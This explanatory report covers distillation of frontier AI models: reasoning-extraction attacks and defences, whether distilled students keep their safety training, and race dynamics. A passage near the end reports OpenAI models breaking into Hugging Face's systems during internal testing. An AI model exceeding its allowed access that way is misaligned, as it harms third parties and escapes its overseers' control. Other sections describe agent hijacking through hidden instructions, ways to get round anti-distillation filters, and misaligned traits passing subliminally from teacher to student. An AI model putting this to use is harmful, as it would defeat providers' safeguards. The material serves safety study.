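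These fixes create extra work for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool results. With OpenAI's new models, such a change now makes the API discard all the reasoning after the edited point. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without changing what is already there, or shortening it with its own compaction function, which preserves later reasoning.

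In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that could let reasoning pass from one model to another. Encrypted reasoning is useful only if a model can read it again later, so every feature that makes rereading it more convenient needs its own protection.

### Models that refuse and filters that check them

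OpenAI also trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to obtain their reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. Separate classifiers, models that sort text into permitted and forbidden, check what customers send and what the main model returns. O'Shei reports that the output check includes the instructions a model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer.

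OpenAI trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation, because a model that refused every question about its reasoning would be useless to a student who wants to see how to solve an equation. But rivals can train on these explanations too. When DeepSeek asked Claude to explain finished answers, Claude wrote new text each time, so encrypting its original reasoning traces would have made no difference. Anthropic said in February that it had built classifiers to detect such requests.

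Anthropic's newer classifier works in two stages and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but these may still make up a large share of the requests it blocks. If one request in 1,000 were an attempt to extract reasoning, a classifier that caught 90% of attempts and wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests would block about 9 attempts and 10 legitimate requests in every 10,000. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that such filters block, including those blocked by mistake. It also imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying.

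On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and 日本時事新聞 notes that the figure covers Anthropic's own infrastructure, so it may miss some extraction through other companies' clouds.

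A cut of this size could still leave a rival with useful material. A campaign that would have collected 20 billion tokens of reasoning would instead get between 200 million and 2 billion, or about 33,000 to 330,000 traces of 6,000 tokens each. Followers that need only a few good examples of a new skill would lose less than those that want to fill a whole fine-tuning set.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, attracted the same interest. At the end of October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on it. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identified the models that benefited as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few days later. If so, both labs were still getting useful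 text from OpenAI after it had shut down the July campaign. That doesn't mean they obtained any hidden reasoning, because Astra's answers, summaries and grades could have helped too.

On 20 November, OpenAI published the results of a test in which six AI attackers tried to extract reasoning. The attackers had only the information an outside customer would have, and they adapted their approach to the model's replies. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

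| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Fixing the July flaw did not make OpenAI's reasoning safe. More than a month after stopping that campaign, the company released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's own attackers could extract earlier reasoning from the model more than half the time.

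A rival would choose whichever method works best, so the relevant change is from 54.0% to 0.9%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, one success takes an average of $1/p$ attempts:

$$\frac{1}{0.540}\approx1.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{0.009}\approx111$$

Assuming each attempt costs 10 cents, the price of a trace rises from 19 cents to about $11. A thousand traces would cost $11,000, which a rival company could afford. A million, about the size of a large fine-tuning set, would cost $11 million instead of $185,000. The rival would also fail about 110 times for each success, and each failure gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

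OpenAI ran the test itself. It also changed both the model and the safeguards, so the improvement may not come from the safeguards alone. The averages could also hide one very good attacker. If each of the six made the same number of attempts and only one succeeded, a 0.9% average would mean that attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time. More importantly, the test measures resistance only to the kinds of attack these attackers came up with, and outsiders had found new flaws in July, August and October. OpenAI also didn't publish a false alarm rate, so its safeguards may block more legitimate requests than Anthropic's do.

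### Changing the text so that students learn less

A lab could instead let customers read the reasoning but alter it so that it makes poor training material. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The owner uses a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student. Before the teacher chooses a token, the owner estimates how much training on each possible token would harm the proxy.

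Let $\theta$ be the proxy's parameters and $\ell(\theta)$ its error on a set of test problems. A training step on token $v$, following text $c$, moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla\log p_\theta(v\mid c)$. If the step is small, the proxy's error changes in proportion to

$$\Delta(v)=\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta),\,\nabla\log p_\theta(v\mid c)\big\rangle$$

A positive $\Delta(v)$ means that learning this token would make the proxy worse. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability

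$$q(v\mid c)\propto p_T(v\mid c)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$$

where $p_T$ is its normal probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alteration. Suppose the teacher would normally write "so" with a probability of 60%, "hence" with 39.9% and a nonsense word with 0.1%, and that $\lambda\Delta$ is 0, 1 and 5 for these words. The new probabilities are 33%, 59% and 8%. Nobody would mind reading "hence" instead of "so", but the nonsense word has become about 80 times as likely.

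Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical sentences, nonsensical words and endless repetition. One altered solution to a school mathematics problem contains the phrase "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". Another method from 2025, Defensive Output Generation, retrains the teacher's last layer. Its text looks more plausible at first, but changes the subject abruptly or repeats itself in different words. A follower can get round both methods by asking again, or by discarding traces that a small model flags as damaged.

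Hartman and colleagues therefore treat the defence as a game in which the follower responds to whatever the owner does. The owner looks for

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B}\ \inf_{A\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_x\big[L(A(\tilde D);x)\big]$$

Here $\tilde D$ is the set of traces the owner releases, $\mathcal B$ contains the alterations that are hard enough to detect, $A$ is the follower's way of cleaning and training on the traces, and $L$ is the resulting student's error on question $x$. The owner wants the error to be high even when the follower picks the best procedure in $\mathcal F$. Suppose a crude alteration lowers a student's score by 20 points if the follower trains on everything, but by only 3 if it filters the traces first. A subtle alteration lowers the score by 8 points without filtering and 7 with filtering. The owner should choose the subtle alteration, because a sensible follower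 would filter.

An owner can limit detection by keeping the altered distribution $q$ close to the original $p$. Someone who has clean traces for comparison needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{D(q\,\|\,p)}$$

altered traces to recognise the alteration with a probability of $\delta$ of missing it, where $D$ is the measure of difference between distributions introduced earlier. If $D$ is 0.01 per trace and $\delta$ is 1%, about 460 traces are enough, and a follower may have a million. But a follower usually has no clean traces from the same teacher, and even if it realises that the owner has altered the collection, it may not know which traces to discard.

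Hartman and colleagues' own method deletes a few sentences from a finished trace without changing the answer. It targets "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. It finds them by measuring which sentences the teacher still attends to much later in the trace. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on another model's mathematical reasoning, and the correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings of important sentences rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Deleting anchors made distillation less effective for students with 1 to 3 billion parameters on three sets of problems.

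This may not hold for larger students. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt R1's traces from its answers, their students sometimes learned more from the cleaner, rebuilt traces than from the originals. A follower could similarly use a helper model to fill the gaps left by deleted sentences. Later reinforcement learning may also remove much of the remaining damage, as Javaheri and colleagues found with other defences.

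Other researchers have tried to deal with followers that adapt. Hartman and colleagues cite Allouah and colleagues (2026), who also describe a game against an adaptive student and derive a defence that combines the probabilities of several models when choosing each token. Diao and colleagues (2026) use the fact that distillers spread their requests over many accounts. Their method links the random choices behind replies to similar prompts, so that a hundred accounts asking nearly the same question get less varied solutions, while an individual customer notices nothing. This should make it less useful to sample one problem many times, but do little against a follower that asks each question only once. Two further evaluations found that the success of such defences depends on the task, the amount of data and the follower's type of access.

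These methods can make reasoning traces less useful to honest users in different ways. Antidistillation sampling can make a trace unreadable. The deletion method keeps the trace readable but removes statements of uncertainty first, then planning and self-checks. Although it deletes only sentences that repeat information found elsewhere in the trace, a deleted remark such as "Wait, I made a mistake" might have alerted a reader to check the answer.

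### Finding coordinated accounts

The remaining defences concern who sends the requests. A limit on requests per account would have done little against the July campaign, whose users sent an average of four prompts each during the two peak days. Providers therefore compare accounts with each other. If one ordinary account in 1,000 sends a prompt of some unusual form, about four in a group of 4,000 unrelated accounts should do so. If 2,000 do, chance is not a plausible explanation, even if each account looks ordinary on its own. Signs of such coordination helped expose the February campaigns against Claude, and Anthropic exchanges technical warning signs with other labs and cloud providers.

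When OpenAI decides that a group of accounts belongs together, it acts against the whole group. This affects between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt.

How quickly a lab bans accounts matters because new ones are cheap. Suppose a replacement costs a reseller $5. The accounts in Anthropic's February accusations averaged about 690 exchanges each, so replacing them would add less than one cent per exchange, or about $120,000 for the 16.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. If Anthropic banned each account after four exchanges, the same number of exchanges would require $20.5 million worth of accounts.

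When labs ban accounts quickly, they also have less time to tell a distiller from a customer with unusual habits. A company that tests thousands of versions of a prompt can look much like a lab collecting training data. The resellers' mixed traffic makes the two even harder to tell apart.

### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks could make replacement accounts more expensive. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that distillers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that connects third parties directly to its models, but not for a company that only builds a model into its own app. The new rules also forbid customers to extract protected reasoning or prepare training data for a competing model on somebody else's behalf,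 even if they don't train a model themselves.

A check at registration shows who opened an account, but not who will use it or what they will do with the replies. A genuine developer can pass every check and then resell access. Stricter checks also deter people who only want to try a model. As the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate in April, AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Approving resellers is probably more efficient than checking every customer, since one reseller can supply thousands of accounts, but the resellers that matter most already operate without permission.

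Anthropic says these defences have also cost it "meaningful" revenue, because it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At the list prices of Claude Opus 5.5, with four input tokens for every output token, each trillion tokens would have brought in $7.2 million. That is little for a company with more than 1,000 customers who each spend over $1 million a year, though a smaller provider might find such revenue harder to refuse.

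This lets rivals turn to other models. According to 许, Anthropic warned that its efforts could be futile if distillers switch to less protected models, and Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models already. If a trace costs $11 to get from OpenAI and 50 cents from another provider's model of similar ability, a follower will choose the cheaper one. Strong protection helps a lab most when its model can do something that no other available model can.

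## Whether copied models lose their safeguards

The leading labs warn that a model trained on a rival's replies will have the rival's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February that such models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and the Frontier Model Forum thinks they learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training. OpenAI told Congress much the same. Officials treat distillation as a security matter largely because of this claim, but neither Anthropic nor the Forum published test results with it. Other researchers' tests have had mixed results.

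### What the replies leave out

Some safeguards sit outside the model. If someone asks Claude for help with a cyberattack, a separate classifier may block the request, and Anthropic may close the account. A student model can't learn either of these safeguards from Claude's text, so the lab training it has to build its own filters and monitoring if it wants them.

Refusals are different, because the model itself writes them and a student can learn them from examples. But the student is trained only on the examples the copier chooses to collect. If those are all ordinary coding problems, the student isn't trained on how to answer a request for malware. Training still changes the weights that produce refusals, so the student may become more or less likely to comply. If a few of the coding prompts trigger refusals, a copier who wants working code will probably delete those replies.

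A lab that wants its copied model to refuse harmful requests can collect examples of refusals from the original model. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar when it had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways censors would accept. Student models also pick up a teacher's manner without anyone intending it, as suggested by the Chinese models that introduce themselves as Claude. A student could likewise learn to refuse if the lab left enough refusals in the training text.

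### Students that became less safe, and some that became safer

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested what happens when the copier collects only harmless text. They put medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of its answers, for about $12 in total. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones. Then they gave all the models harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a prescription, and had a moderation model judge the replies.

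| Model | Failed to refuse (50 handwritten requests) | Unsafe replies (same 50) | Unsafe replies (5,000 generated requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3 8B after training | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The student became less safe, but this is weak evidence that it lost its teacher's protections. Llama had few refusals to lose, since it already failed to refuse 78% of the requests. Meditron, the teacher, was not very safe either. The scoring is also odd, because it must have counted at least half of Meditron's replies as both refusals and unsafe.

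The student seems to have learned some unsafe behaviour from Meditron. The student gave 43 unsafe replies and Meditron gave 33, and the moderation model judged the two differently on only 10 requests. The student must therefore have failed on every request where Meditron failed, plus 10 more.

A more serious problem is that Jahan and Sun compared the student with its teacher and with untrained Llama, but not with a Llama trained on medical answers from another source, such as doctors. Any medical fine-tuning might have done the same damage. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that the details of training matter. Distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the damage depended partly on the template, the fixed text placed around each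 training prompt. The copier chooses the template, whoever owns the teacher.

Training a model on a safe model's responses doesn't always make it safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained three small models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them resist jailbreaks in many languages. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but all three small models became easier to jailbreak after the training.

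In *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the student models became much safer, although Hartman and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that distilled models often lose their safety training. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was itself distilled. Shi and colleagues gave it 10,000 jailbreak requests along with a written safety policy, and it reasoned about each request before replying. They discarded the harmful replies and trained small students on the rest, without showing the students the policy. A second round of training taught the students to reason only about the kinds of attack that had fooled them before and to answer everything else directly.

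| Student | Text it learned from | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | o1-mini's responses | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | o1-mini's responses | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Safety reasoning and replies | 42.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Safety reasoning and replies | 46.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Safety reasoning and replies | 32.5% | 3.4% |

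The two experiments used different attacks, so only the direction of change is comparable. The students in *EASE* kept their mathematical ability, with scores on school problems changing by less than half a point. Training on the reasoning seems to have been important, because when Shi and colleagues trained the smallest student on direct replies alone, attacks still succeeded 23.3% of the time. A follower copying from a closed model would see its refusals but not the full reasoning behind them.

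The teacher model's quality also mattered. Students of a 7-billion-parameter teacher that sometimes gave harmful answers learned less about safety, even after the researchers removed those answers.

Two other studies found mixed results. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 gained 25.3% in safety when trained on data from Qwen3-8B, but training on another family's data always made the student worse at reasoning. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation. All six refused risky questions less often afterwards, but most also gave fewer harmful answers, so a lower refusal rate did not always mean a less safe model. Two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave more harmful answers.

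### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up traits that never appear in the text it learns from. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also found that a teacher with harmful tendencies could pass them on through numbers, code or reasoning traces, even after filtering.

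The effect was strong mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and a small change $\Delta_T$ gives the teacher its love of owls. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is a positive step size. Therefore

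$$\langle\Delta_S,\Delta_T\rangle=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A student with the same base model as its teacher never moves away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the base models differ, the student's derivatives differ from the teacher's, so training can move the student in either direction.

A student model can pick up harmful tendencies from its teacher even if the teacher writes none of the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give bad advice, then used them to train students built from the same original model. In one version, the student wrote its own replies to harmless prompts and the teacher only scored the tokens. The student still became misaligned, more so than with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies. Training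 with an aligned teacher also realigned a misaligned student.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. Without the system prompt used in training, the figure was only 12.9%.

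*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect with full fine-tuning and, much more weakly, between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. With different architectures, only 14% of students did so, and their median increase was 2.5 points.

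DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrain their own base models, so training on Claude's text about unrelated subjects should pass on little of its character. This limits the spread of hidden faults, but training on a million of Claude's coding answers is also unlikely to give their models its caution about weapons. A lab would have to train on explicit examples of that caution to copy it.

The risk is greater inside a single lab. Labs now merge specialist models by having them score a student model's attempts, and if all these models share a base model, a fault in one specialist could spread to the merged model. Filtering the training data might not prevent this, as *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) warns that unsafe habits can get past safety checks on the data without anyone intending it.

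### Government tests of Chinese models

Government testers have found weak safeguards in several models from the accused labs. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent do something harmful, such as sending out its user's private data.

CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, would help develop working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

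The newest detailed test is of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI found better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. British and American testers reported on 23 July that K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*).

These tests show what the models will do but not why, and there are at least three possible reasons. Distillation may have weakened the student's refusals or failed to pass on the teacher's. The lab that trained the student may have done little safety training of its own, which could also happen with a model trained entirely on the lab's own data. Or the lab may have released the weights, which lets anyone run the model without filters and train its refusals away.

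The testers published K3's result before Moonshot released the weights, so the release can't explain it. The release did make matters worse, because people could then run K3 on their own machines without going through Moonshot's API and any protections there. The same is true of any open-weight model, whether or not it was trained on a rival's outputs. A distilled model available only through its owner's API can have filters and monitoring like any other model.

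It is harder to tell whether weak safeguards result from distillation or from a lab's neglect of safety work. American agencies also accuse Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, of distillation, yet its model resists hijacking better. This suggests that a lab's own work matters, but the evidence is limited because nobody knows how much each lab copied. Leading labs can also give the small models they distil from their own large ones whatever safety training they choose. Distillation therefore doesn't force a lab to release an unprotected model, though it may give a lab a dangerous ability that the lab hasn't yet learned to control.

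### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A follower could add its own safeguard by removing cyberattack material from its training data, including any that came from a rival. Suppose a lab's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its next model would score 90% if trained with that material and 80% if trained without it.

The removal would double the model's failure rate on the test, from 10% to 20%, but the lab would give up only 10 of the 60 points it would otherwise have gained over the previous model. A model that scores 80% is still good at hacking, so the removal would be better evidence that the lab is willing to sacrifice some performance than that the model is safe.

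Leaving material out of the training data offers some protection even after the weights are public, which gives it an advantage over training a model to refuse. Undoing a refusal only requires making the model willing to use what it already knows, while undoing the removal requires finding suitable material and training the model on it. That is quite possible, since much writing about cyberattacks is public. The removal also affects only what the model can do, so a lower score doesn't show whether it refuses harmful requests.

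A teacher model's filters can have a similar effect, if The Decoder is right that they left Moonshot few examples of cyberattacks to copy when training K3. But that protection would last only until the student model learned the skill from another teacher or through its own training.

### How to isolate the effect of distillation

To measure how copied text affects ability, CNAS described comparing models trained with and without it. The same comparison works for safety if researchers also vary the safety training. They would train four copies of one base model, one for each combination of copied text and safety training, using the same prompts for all four and matching the quality of the answers.

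| Source of the answers | No safety training | Identical safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | A | B |
| Lab's own model or paid experts | C | D |

Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a copy helps with. The effect of using a rival's text is then

$$H_A-H_C$$

The difference $H_A-H_B$ shows how much a follower could improve a distilled model by spending money on safety. If $H_B$ stayed above $H_D$, distilled models would be harder to make safe even with the same effort. Researchers could then fine-tune B and D on a small, fixed budget to remove their refusals, and the rise in $H$ would measure the added danger of releasing the weights. A fifth copy, trained on the rival's answers including its refusals, would show how much of the rival's protection a willing developer could copy.

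In Jahan and Sun's experiment, a Llama trained on Meditron's text gave unsafe replies 86% of the time, compared with 46% for the same model without that training. The experiment did not include a Llama trained on doctors' answers. If such a model had given 80% unsafe replies, only 6 of the 40 percentage points would be due to Meditron's text. A fair comparison would also require the trained models to score similarly on ordinary tasks, because a more capable model can give more useful help with a harmful task.

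OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained students on their own models' reasoning to measure how much ability it transfers. They could begin by giving harmful requests to those students and to the models the students started from, then publishing both sets of results. They would still have to train C to show that distillation caused any difference.

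## How being copied changes the leading labs' safety practices

A lab with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to test its models, and distillation may take that time away. Hansen applies this argument to the whole country, saying that a law against distillation would give the United States time to develop its models safely. But fear of copying could also make a lab more careful, leading it to hold back a dangerous model or check its customers more closely.

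### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about lost time mathematically, though it predates concerns about distillation. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

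Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below $s-\Delta$, so winning is worth at most $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

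$$s(1-e)\ge s-\Delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition. For example, suppose each month of lead adds 0.05 in capability and $e$ is 0.5. A nine-month lead gives $\Delta=0.45$ and a safety level of 0.9, so the chance of disaster is 10%. If copying cuts the lead to five months, $\Delta$ falls to 0.25, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

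Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies these formulas to four cases. Only the comparisons matter, because the percentages depend on arbitrary values.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
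| Capability matters half as much ($\mu=0.5$) | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity ($e=0.5$) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Copying could make the race more dangerous. It brings the teams' capabilities closer together, so a team can more easily win by skimping on safety, much as it could with a smaller $\mu$. It can also bring more teams into contention, and accusations of theft probably increase enmity. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also found, to their surprise, that risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Today's labs publish scores for the models they release, so the last column is the closest to their situation, although they know less about each other's unreleased models.

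Being able to copy could also make a follower less desperate to win, because a team that expects to learn from the winner's model loses less by coming second. The limit on the leader's safety depends on the size of that loss. If copying cut $\Delta$ from 0.45 to 0.25 but also cut the follower's $e$ from 0.5 to 0.28, the leader could still choose a safety level of about 0.9. This would not help if the first powerful AI gave its owner a decisive advantage before anyone could copy it.

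### Nine months or five

Real labs release one model after another instead of competing for a single prize. Suppose a leading lab has just finished training a model, and a follower will release an equally good one in nine months. The leading lab can test for up to nine months and still release first. If the follower has learned from the lab's earlier models and is only five months behind, that limit falls to five months. Measured gaps to Chinese labs range from about two to eight months, so the real limit may be even shorter.

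But if the follower can learn only from the new model, it can't start copying until the leading lab releases that model, so testing delays the follower too. The table shows how many months the leading lab would have the market to itself. The last column assumes that the follower needs five months to match a model it can copy, or nine months from the start without copying.

| Months of testing | No copying | Follower copied earlier models | Follower copies the new model after release |
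|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | None, as the follower releases first | 3 |

In the last column, the first four months of testing don't shorten the lab's time alone on the market, although they do delay its revenue. Copying a new model therefore makes it less profitable without rewarding a rushed release. Copying earlier models, however, does pressure labs to shorten testing. Followers appear to copy both new and earlier models, since MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day but Moonshot probably built K3 with more help from older ones.

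The example also assumes that the leading lab wants to be first and would use its lead for testing, when it might prefer to release early and make money. It further assumes that testing takes months even with extra staff, and that the follower releases its model as soon as it is ready. If the follower also tests for two months, the leader gets two more months for testing.

A more doubtful assumption is that the copier is the nearest rival. If a lab's rivals are $L_1, L_2, \dots$ months behind, the longest delay $d$ it can afford is

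$$d\le\min(L_1,L_2,\dots)$$

American labs would pressure each other not to slow down even if nobody copied them. If OpenAI were one month behind Anthropic, Anthropic could spend one month on testing without losing its lead, regardless of whether Moonshot was five months behind or nine. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July statement in which senior employees of several leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

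Copying matters more if the leading labs agree to slow down together. Their nearest rival is then the best lab outside the agreement, so in this example the agreement could last nine months without copying and five with it. *America First*, an openly speculative Substack essay, suggests that slowing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If followers depend heavily on the leaders' outputs, a pause in releases would give them less to learn from, and the leaders would regain some of the four months lost to copying.

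People disagree about how much a few extra months would help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, neither five months nor nine would be enough, and only an international agreement could provide the time.

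### Holding models back

Some defences against copying also make misuse harder. According to Johnson, OpenAI tightened its signup and infrastructure controls and expanded its network monitoring after the July campaign. Criminals who want anonymous accounts now have to get past the same controls. But hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop the model from answering dangerous questions. OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters in July that technology could help solve distillation (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). A lab that agrees may spend more on security, though the money could come from other safety work.

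Copying can also make a new model not worth building. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns an extra $600 million for each month that no rival can match it. A nine-month lead would bring in $5.4 billion, but if copying shortened the lead to five months, it would bring in only $3 billion. If the lab decided not to build the model, safety researchers would have more time before the next advance, but the lab would have less revenue to spend on their research.

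Another response is to keep the best model for the lab's own staff. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, but the lab can still use it to write code and develop the next one. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* says the fight against distillation could lead to more limited releases. As *America First* points out, slower public releases needn't slow progress inside the labs much. Outside researchers and governments would then be judging the technology by weaker models than the ones the labs use internally.

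A model can do harm even if it never leaves the lab. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them internally. Amodei has proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can examine training and internal practices as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with such evaluators.

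### What the labs have said and done

The labs' safety frameworks, their published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, have taken competitors' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to it, and must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2025. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because this would add little to the overall risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

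Copying could trigger both provisions, though neither was about distillation. If a follower's model learned dangerous biology from Claude's outputs and was released without safeguards, Anthropic could argue that its own strict safeguards prevent little harm because people can get the same help elsewhere. It could then weaken them on those grounds even if it still had a long lead. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see if it makes such a decision.

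The best-known restricted release is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic declined to offer to the public in April 2026. StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* says Anthropic gave safety concerns as the reason. Withholding Mythos also kept rivals from training on it, which may have been a second motive. But it was probably not the main one, because in June Anthropic released Fable, a model of the same class, to the public.

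The government caused the next restrictions. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recalls that after Fable's suspension in June, the government also restricted access to OpenAI's models. So a release can be restricted for reasons other than the lab's own fear of rivals.

OpenAI refused to supply Astra to the coding company Cursor, citing Musk's testimony about xAI. This refusal is a clearer response to copying, but OpenAI still released Astra to other customers.

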